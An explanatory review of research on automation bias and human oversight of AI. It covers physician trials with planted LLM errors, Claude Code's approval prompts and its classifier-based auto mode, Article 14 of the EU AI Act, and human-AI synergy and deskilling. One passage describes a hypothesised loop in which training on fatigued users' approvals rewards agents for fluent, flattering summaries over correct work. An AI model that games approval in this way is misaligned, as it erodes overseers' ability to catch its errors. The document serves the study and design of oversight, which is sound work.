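Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 for their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All of the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to assess the output. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual reference sources.

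The researchers randomly chose 22 physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. In one of them, the advice cited a muscle test that was not in the patient's file. According to Bihorac, the patient had drooping eyelids and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable muscle disease, but the recommended diagnosis was ALS, which is usually fatal. Three reviewers, who did not know which advice each physician had received, scored the diagnoses, the supporting and opposing evidence, and the proposed next steps.

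The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given partly wrong advice scored 73.3%. Their preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages understate the effect of the errors, because the second group received sound advice in three of the six cases. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 23 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so its errors could not have affected the rest.

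However, every physician in the trial had access to AI, so the trial cannot show whether partly wrong advice is worse than none. Some of the gap may reflect the loss of three helpful recommendations. The trial also cannot show whether the course helped, because everyone took it.

### Physicians whose patients contradicted the AI

Physicians might learn from their own patients that an AI is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this online with 223 physicians. Each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

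The classification had no bearing on whether patients recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. The physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug as the correct rating.

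| | Patients labelled highly sensitive | Patients labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share who got the drug | 89% | 56% |
| Experiment 1: average rating (correct rating 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Experiment 2: share who got the drug | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: average rating (correct rating 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the physicians withheld an effective drug from 44% of the patients with the less favourable label. Their view of the AI's reliability made no clear difference to how often they gave the drug.

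A physician in the first experiment could reasonably have continued to give the labels some weight, because the evidence against them was limited. A typical physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other, so the difference between the two groups' recovery rates has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. The high ratings of a useless drug are harder to defend. The highest average ratings in both experiments were close to 70, which was the percentage of treated patients who recovered. The physicians may have judged the drug by its apparent successes and not checked how many patients recovered without it.

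The effect may not be specific to AI. Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern among members of the public in an earlier study that did not describe the classification as AI-based. The physicians also lacked the medical histories and test results they would have in a clinic.

### Physicians with an AI that got worse

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment that Schlicker and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. In the experiment, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered from 90% to 60%, then to 50% and finally to 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% did so when asked directly.

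In the last block, the researchers also mismatched the audio and visual cues. The AI was always wrong by then, and the physicians overrode it more often than not, but they still gave a wrong answer about four times in ten. Neely does not report how well they would have done alone, so it is unclear how many of these errors the AI caused. The experiment tested one diagnostic skill, 38% of the participants were still in training, and most real systems fail less abruptly.

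Researchers created the errors in all these experiments, and ordinary practice may differ. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by those who did not. A classifier could not distinguish the two sets better than chance, which suggests that the physicians were not simply copying the chatbot's assessments. But the comparison does not show how physicians would respond to a serious error, and copying would be hard to detect if the chatbot wrote what the physician would have written anyway.

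### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing interrupts habit at the moment of decision so that people think for themselves. In its best-known form, users give their own answer before they see the AI's. Clinicians already used similar methods, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing online with 199 people. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace 75% of the time. Otherwise, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing another.

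Some participants saw the AI's advice and explanation immediately. The forcing designs made others either answer first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it. The table shows how often participants identified the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
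| Accepted the AI's answer when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, although people with no AI still did much better on those questions. It did not significantly improve accuracy overall. The figures imply that people with forcing did slightly worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67% against 72%, so they may have rejected some good advice too.

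Participants were best at avoiding the AI's errors with the designs they liked and trusted least, so companies may be reluctant to use those designs. Cognitive forcing also mainly helped people who enjoy mental effort, cutting their acceptance of wrong advice from 77% to 57%. Among other participants, acceptance fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant.

In the heart-sound study, forcing did not help. In the last block, physicians who formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

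Neither study found that forcing people to think first improved overall accuracy, but their results differ when the AI is wrong, possibly because the tasks differed. Someone who has looked carefully at a plate may notice a pile of rice that the AI missed. A heart sound is harder to judge, and a physician who is unsure of their first answer has little reason to defend it. Thinking first helps only if it gives people grounds to question the AI's answer. The physicians had also started with an AI that was right 90% of the time, so they may have learned to defer to it when it disagreed with them.

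The studies are also hard to compare directly. Buçinca and colleagues' main result combined three kinds of forcing, only one of which required people to answer first, so it doesn't test answering first on its own, though they found no significant differences among the three. If the heart-sound researchers divided their 48 physicians evenly, each group had only 24, and the apparent harm from forcing may be due to chance.

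Bihorac describes another trial, by researchers at Stanford and Microsoft, in which 70 physicians worked through written cases. Their reasoning scores averaged 82% when they gave their opinion first and 85% when the AI answered first, which was not a significant difference. But when the AI was given a physician's three diagnoses before answering, its own list included all three in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. A physician could easily mistake that agreement for independent confirmation. Software that asks for the user's opinion first should therefore withhold it from the AI until the AI has answered.

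### Whether accepting wrong advice is irrational

Researchers often call overreliance a bias, which implies that people reasoned badly. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that most experiments cannot show this. Someone who takes an umbrella because rain is likely has made a good decision even if the day stays dry, so researchers should compare people's choices with the best choice they could have made from the information they had.

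If a physician with 100 patients disagrees with an AI about 30 of them, the AI might be right about 20 of those 30. A physician who knows this but can't tell which 20 will get the most diagnoses right, on average, by switching to the AI's answer every time. The physician would then accept every wrong answer from the AI, a resistance rate of 0%, which looks like severe automation bias even though no other policy would do better. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore compares people's results with the best that anyone could get by combining their predictions with the AI's.

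Hullman and colleagues want experimenters to tell participants how their answers will be scored and to give them enough information to work out the best answer. Telling them the AI's accuracy may not be enough. If an AI predicts late flights, for example, the share of its warnings that are right depends on how common delays are, so a participant who does not know this cannot tell how seriously to take a warning.

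One review examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Of these, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information to find the best answer in at least one version of the task. At least 14 of the 39 paid everyone the same amount regardless of their answers.

Later experiments face the same criticism. Vinas and colleagues did not tell the physicians whether anyone had validated the AI. They accept that deferring to it may have been sensible, since clinicians learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. But they argue that the recovery rates should at least have affected the physicians' ratings of the drug. The criticism is weaker in the myasthenia gravis case, because the patient's file gave physicians a specific reason to doubt the advice.

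Hullman and colleagues accept that AI can make decisions worse. A randomised experiment can show this even if nobody behaved irrationally, and a wrong diagnosis harms the patient whether or not the physician was irrational. But the remedy designers should choose depends on the reason for the mistake. Physicians who could spot an error but do not look for it may need to slow down, whereas those who cannot tell which answers are wrong need better information.

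In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, all 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases. The researchers had inserted errors into three of the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9. Because the group saw all the cues together, it is unclear which of them helped. Other models may also catch inserted errors more easily than mistakes they would make themselves.

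## Human oversight of systems that act

The physicians in these experiments were judging advice, and a wrong answer could do harm only if a physician acted on it. An agent takes actions itself. A coding agent asked to let a shop's customers change their delivery address may read thirty files, edit eight, install outside software and run a command on the live database. It may already have caused harm by the time the programmer sees the result.

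Developers cannot test for every such mistake before release, because agents choose their own steps and developers cannot list all the sequences they might follow. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, conclude that people have to supervise agents as they run, and note that this mostly falls to the user. The programmer wants the new feature finished, but also has to notice that the next command would delete customer records. While a chatbot's user has one answer to check at a time, an agent's user has to keep track of its plan, the tools it picks, the instructions it gives them and everything it has already changed, all of which the agent can produce faster than anyone can read.

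### How people respond to approval prompts

A common safeguard is to ask the user to approve each step that could do damage. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic concedes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts for permission to run commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code asks them to approve, so they are willing to refuse when a question seems worth thinking about. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the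 permission prompts switched off.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than programmers at work. Each tester also faced only one dangerous command, so the fall in refusals from 17% to 5% is a difference between separate groups of people. Those who had got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers. But fatigue cannot explain why only 17% refused near the start.

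Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts. In its "auto mode", software called a classifier checks each action and blocks those it labels risky. The agent then tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans since August 2026.

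The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 that the classifier had let through, so using both would have stopped 943. This comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it does not measure how often the classifier blocks harmless ones.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

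### Four conditions for effective oversight

The testers had the power to stop the dangerous command with one click, but most did not use it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that power is only one of four conditions an overseer must meet to reduce risk. The table applies these conditions to a programmer who supervises a coding agent.

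| Condition | What the overseer needs | How the programmer might lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An available action that would really prevent or reduce the harm | The stop button works only after the current batch of commands has finished |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of what would reduce it | The prompt shows a command to delete a folder, but not that the folder holds the only copy of the customer records |
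| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | This is the 150th prompt of the day |
| Fitting intentions | The will to reduce risk, with due regard for everyone affected | The programmer's bonus depends on how many features they finish |

An overseer is effective only with enough information, the attention to use it, and a way to stop the system in time. For example, more information does not help a programmer who has stopped reading it, and even a rested, well-informed programmer cannot intervene effectively if the stop button works too late.

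Sterz and colleagues point out that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. By that standard, a programmer who could not have known that the folder held the only copy is not morally responsible for its loss, even if their name is on the approval. Courts may decide differently, since legal responsibility has its own rules.

Some measures help with one condition and harm another. People who expect to justify their decisions may pay more attention, but they may overrule a system less often if they have to file a report each time. An agent's approval prompts have a similar flaw if approving takes one key and refusing requires typing an explanation. Intentions are the hardest condition for a designer to influence. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops about the design of oversight jobs, suggests that more motivating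 and satisfying work could help, though such work cannot stop people with bad motives.

The definition is deliberately vague about how much knowledge or power is enough, because that depends on the setting. It works well as a checklist for diagnosing why oversight failed, but it cannot predict how many errors an overseer will catch, which has to be measured.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems. Under Article 14, the provider (usually the developer) must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the current text, lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

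- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it safely to a halt with a stop button or something similar

Oversight measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. When a system uses biometric data, such as faces, to identify people at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 26 requires an organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

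Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its purpose. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists the high-risk areas in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education, essential services, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the administration of justice. A coding agent that edits a shop's website would probably fall outside these areas, but an agent that screens job applicants would probably be covered. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

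The EU postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 14, to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, mainly because technical standards and national supervision were not ready. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore buy a hiring system in November 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 applying.

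Sterz and colleagues find Article 14 uneven. It clearly requires a stop button, but its requirement that overseers properly understand a system's limits could mean almost anything. It specifically mentions automation bias but not exhaustion or motivation. It also covers the system's output but not its input, although an overseer may need to understand both. It sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so courts will have to decide what counts as effective oversight.

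### Whether oversight rules protect anyone

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that such policies can do more harm than good. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on this oversight and found that they rarely cited evidence that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Most of the evidence suggests that they cannot. Police in London overestimated the accuracy of matches from a live facial recognition system by a factor of three. American judges often overrule risk scores, typically to detain people whom the algorithm would have released, and tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

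Green also claims that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that it would have been the same without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score that is not allowed to change any sentence cannot improve sentencing. If the court did not trust COMPAS, it should have kept the scores out of sentencing.

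The rules can also shift blame to the overseer. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the companies behind the software and the city's police chief all blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators had been careless, but police leaders had chosen to use the software.

Defenders of oversight can point to cases where it worked, such as Green's example of a child-welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overruled many of an algorithm's mistaken scores. Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed, but would not dismiss oversight before working out when it is effective. Their account of responsibility also supports part of Green's complaint, because it gives an overseer who lacked knowledge or power a principled defence against blame.

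The AI Act closes one loophole that worried Green. Some laws restrict only decisions that are "solely" automated, so an organisation can escape them by adding a person who approves everything. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class. An employer would gain no exemption by having someone sign off each rejection, though this approval could still give the employer and the public a false sense of security.

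Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that critics and lawmakers focus too much on one person and one machine. Professionals develop their judgement by talking to colleagues, to the system's developers and to the people their decisions affect, so oversight depends on those relationships too. This seems right about how people learn to spot errors, but the paper is theoretical and does not test whether such contact helps overseers catch more of them.

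Green instead proposes that a government agency justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval before using it. Green adds that even perfect overseers could not fix a system that violates people's rights when it works as intended, and that good oversight would make such a system harder to oppose. This objection is strong for police surveillance but matters less for a coding agent, since few people object to its purpose.

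### Bainbridge's irony and the worn-down overseer

Green's doubts rest partly on *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge. A company automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the same operator to watch for the machine's mistakes and take over when it fails. The operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, but has to step in when something unusual happens, which is when skill matters most. Operators become less prepared as the machine improves. Judging a machine's answer can also be harder than producing one's own.

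Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer": supervising agents wears down the attention, judgement and skill that supervision requires. A programmer who wrote the code remembers why each part is there, but one who only approves an agent's changes has to work that out from the changes themselves. Experienced programmers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

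Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired programmer approves a plan because its summary is fluent and easy to skim. The agent's developer counts that approval as a success and uses it in training, so the next version produces more summaries of this kind. Careful reading then seems even less necessary, and the quality of approvals falls again. This could happen without any developer intending it, whenever training rewards approval instead of correct work. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a risk they have not observed, though they cite evidence that people prefer and trust models that flatter them.

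They answer three objections:

- **People will adapt, as they did to search engines.** Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns pages to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act. Users do adapt, but Anthropic's figures suggest that many do so by switching the prompts off.
- **Better explanations and logs will solve the problem.** They agree that these are necessary, but tired people do not read them closely, and explanations can increase misplaced trust.
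- **Better-aligned agents will not need overseers.** They reply that agents serving people with conflicting needs will always make some mistakes, and that training on the approvals of worn-down users may make agents worse.

The classifier's results support a limited version of the last objection. Software can already catch clearly dangerous commands far better than the testers did. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

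### Making better use of a reviewer's attention

Suppose a coding agent makes 200 requests a day and 4 of them are harmful. The reviewer reads a quarter of the requests, approves the rest without looking, and spots 80% of the harmful ones among those read. On average, the reviewer stops 4 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.8 harmful requests a day and lets 3.2 through. The share stopped is a fifth, slightly more than Anthropic's testers managed early in their sessions.

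Now suppose the software selects 20 requests for review, including 3 of the 4 harmful ones, and lets the other 180 proceed. The reviewer reads all 20 and stops, on average, 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 harmful requests. This is three times as many as before, while reading less than half as much. Of the 1.6 harmful requests that go through, the reviewer never saw 1 and read but failed to stop 0.6.

The table compares this with other changes. It assumes that clearer previews raise the share of harm the reviewer spots from 80% to 95%, and that tighter permissions make 2 of the 4 harmful actions impossible. In the last row, the software still selects three quarters of the remaining harmful requests.

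| Design | Requests read | Harmful actions stopped or made impossible | Harmful actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for everything | 50 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Prompt for everything, with clearer previews | 50 | 0.95 | 3.05 |
| Selective prompts | 20 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Prompt for everything, with tighter permissions | About 50 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Selective prompts and tighter permissions | About 20 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

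Selective prompts work only if they cover the right actions. If the 20 requests had included just 1 of the harmful ones, the reviewer would have stopped 0.8 harmful actions on average, no better than before. The obvious candidates for a prompt are actions that are irreversible, reach outside the project or affect other people. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who runs three or four agents at once without prompts, but checks each comment an agent writes before it reaches a colleague from another team.

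The selected requests should also include plans, since users already scrutinise them more. But the agent may not follow its plan, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that programmers often assume it will. Software could compare each action with the approved plan and ask again only when they differ. They also suggest letting the agent finish a whole unit of work and then showing all the changes together, which makes related changes easier to judge. This is safe only if the agent works on a separate copy.

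**Previews** make little difference in the table because this reviewer's main problem is failing to read the prompts. They matter more with selection, when the reviewer reads every prompt and the same improvement raises the number of actions stopped from 2.4 to 2.85. A useful preview describes the effect, such as "deletes 12,400 customer records, no backup", because a hurried reader may not understand the command itself.

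**Undo** lets people reverse some harmful actions after they happen. Under selective prompts, 1.6 harmful actions a day go through. If half of these are reversible and somebody notices them in time, the remaining 0.8 a day do lasting damage. Noticing harmful actions is the difficult part, because the reviewer has already let them through.

**Limited permissions** are the only measure here that works when nobody is watching. An agent without access to the live database cannot delete its records, however many prompts the programmer approves. Limits also make an agent less convenient to use. Anthropic describes running its agent in a sealed-off environment as safe but laborious, because each new ability has to be configured. People who find the limits too tight may remove them, as many users did with the prompts.

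Rotating reviewers helps only a little. At the testers' average rate of 13.6%, a reviewer would stop an average of 0.54 of the 4 harmful requests. If changing reviewers often kept the rate at the early figure of 17%, that number would rise only to 0.68. Each new reviewer would also have to work out what the agent had done so far. Rotation makes more sense for long shifts in which every request needs close attention.

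An organisation also has to find out whether its own reviewers catch 80%. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output. Planting enough of them takes time, since a reviewer who catches 8 of 10 could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. To test the selection as well, the organisation has to plant errors among all 200 requests, because reading a random 20 of the 180 unselected requests would turn up the harmful one only about one day in nine. These tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and reviewers will resent them if managers use the results to rate individuals instead of to fix the prompts or schedule breaks.

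None of these measures gives a reviewer a reason to refuse. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that the law calls for someone who can override the system while workplaces penalise people who do. Mitchell and colleagues would remove targets that reward sheer output and separate the reviewer from anyone who gains from approval. A company could have a second programmer, with no stake in the deadline, decide on the few irreversible requests each day. This is manageable with 20 requests, but with 200 the second programmer would soon be approving them without proper review too.

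## What people gain from AI assistance and which skills they lose

A person who reviews an AI's work can improve it by catching mistakes, or make it worse by overruling right answers. To find out which effect is larger, researchers compare the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The result is called augmentation if the two together do better than the person alone, and synergy if they do better than either the person or the AI alone.

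One team ran the same kind of experiment on two tasks, with AI systems of equal accuracy. Participants saw the AI's prediction and then made the final decision.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% right | 73% right | 69% right |
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% right | 73% right | 90% right |

People did better with the AI than without it in both tasks, but people and AI together outperformed the AI alone only in the bird task. A travel website removing fake reviews would have made four fewer mistakes per 100 reviews by using the AI alone than by having people work with it.

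### Augmentation without synergy

These results come from a larger set. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means the average person with AI does better than about 74% of people without it.

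| Comparison | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation: pair against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Synergy: pair against the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy in decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy in creative tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Synergy when the person alone beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy when the AI alone beat the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

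On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it. This would explain why people improved on the AI's bird classifications but not on its judgements of reviews.

The decisions included classifying deepfakes, forecasting demand and diagnosing patients, according to MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024). The creative tasks included summarising social media posts and making images. Only 34 results concerned creative tasks, too few to establish that a person and an AI did better on them together, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant. A likely reason is that creative work can be divided. A person can supply the idea for an image and leave the AI to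 fill in the details. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each worked out a complete answer and the person then chose between them. Only three experiments assigned different parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average was positive, at 0.22, but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, includes zero, so more experiments are needed to tell whether dividing the work helps.

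Most of these experiments used AI that is now well out of date. AI now outperforms people at more tasks, so a new collection of experiments might well find less synergy in decisions. It might also find more augmentation, because people gained most from AI that was better than they were.

The collection also leaves out the benefit of AI on tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do without the other, because Vaccaro and colleagues needed a score for each working alone. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked 331 software developers at Microsoft what AI let them do that they could not do before. Of these, 45% described doing familiar work faster, and 37% described work that had been beyond their reach. These are self-reports from a company that sells AI coding tools, and they do not show how good the new work was. Still, someone who can now build a program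 they could not have attempted before has gained something, even if an expert or a better AI could have built it alone.

### Whether feedback creates synergy

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, think Vaccaro and colleagues' average is too pessimistic because most of the experiments behind it gave people no chance to learn. In 64 of the 74 papers, participants never found out whether their answers were right. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 questions with no practice.

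Berger and colleagues sorted the same 370 results by whether people got feedback and whether the AI explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, synergy was −0.31 (interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both, it was 0.30 (interval −0.18 to 0.48). One interpretation is that people learn which explanations to distrust only after finding that some came with wrong answers.

The positive figure is based on 24 results, and its interval includes zero. None of the experiments varied feedback at random, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways, such as using tasks that suited people better. The pattern remained when Berger and colleagues adjusted for each of Vaccaro's other factors one at a time, but it is still a correlation.

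Even if feedback helps, many workplaces will struggle to supply it. A physician who sends a patient home with the wrong diagnosis may never hear about it. Prompt feedback can also mislead when chance plays a large part in the outcome. The physicians who rated a useless drug highly, for example, had seen the outcome for every fictitious patient.

### Fewer errors in Nairobi's clinics

Two studies in Kenya tested a design in which the clinician decides first and the AI checks, reversing the usual roles. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review the record as the clinician completes each part. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow one means there is advice the clinician can ignore. A red alert interrupts the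 clinician, who must acknowledge it but can leave the decision unchanged.

In early 2025, Penda gave the tool, AI Consult, to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits. Independent physicians rated a sample of 5,666 records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, which amounts to avoiding one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14.

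A randomised trial followed from April to July 2025. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues compared patients of 52 clinical officers who had the AI tool with patients of 51 who did not. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

| Study | Effect on clinicians' work | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|
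| Korom and colleagues, 39,849 visits | 16% fewer diagnostic errors; 13% fewer treatment errors | 3.8% said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% without AI; not significant |
| Agweyu and colleagues, 9,347 patients analysed | Higher odds of an appropriate diagnosis (1.74 times) and treatment plan (1.71 times) | Treatment failed for 2.2%, against 2.0% without AI; not significant |

Odds of 1.74 to 1 would mean, for example, that the share of appropriate diagnoses rose from 50% to about 64%. However, experts in both studies judged care from the written records. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make care look better than it was, so the true effect on errors may be smaller. OpenAI also funded the earlier study and took part in its analysis.

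The trial does not show that the tool made patients worse. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that AI led to about 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in either group, which left little room for improvement. The researchers estimate that a study of rarer events, such as deaths, would need more than 100,000 patients.

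Clinicians also often failed to follow good advice fully. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. Penda had the same problem in the earlier study. It coached clinicians and showed them how often they left a red alert unresolved compared with their colleagues, and the tool's effect on errors then grew.

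An average can also hide a large benefit to a few patients. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a whooshing sound that suggested an infant had a heart defect. She credited AI Consult with helping her catch something she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. The tool cost about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, so even a small benefit to patients would make it worthwhile.

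Breast screening provides stronger evidence about patients, although the AI used there detects cancer in images and does not generate text. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read every mammogram, and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000), which suggests that the reduced workload did not lead to more missed cancers. The trial did not measure deaths.

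### When the AI is switched off

People may do better with AI for years while becoming worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Image-recognition software can highlight possible growths on the screen.

Four Polish centres introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after the software was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before and 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

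All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall. The patients in the later period were slightly younger and more of them were men, but the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. They had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI, so they could not rule out that some other change that winter caused the fall. They also found no change in the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, but these were too rare to support a firm conclusion.

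A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
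| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

While using AI, only the less experienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount. After the AI was removed, neither group's performance differed clearly from its starting level. Six doctors ended up finding polyps less often than before, five more often, and two about as often.

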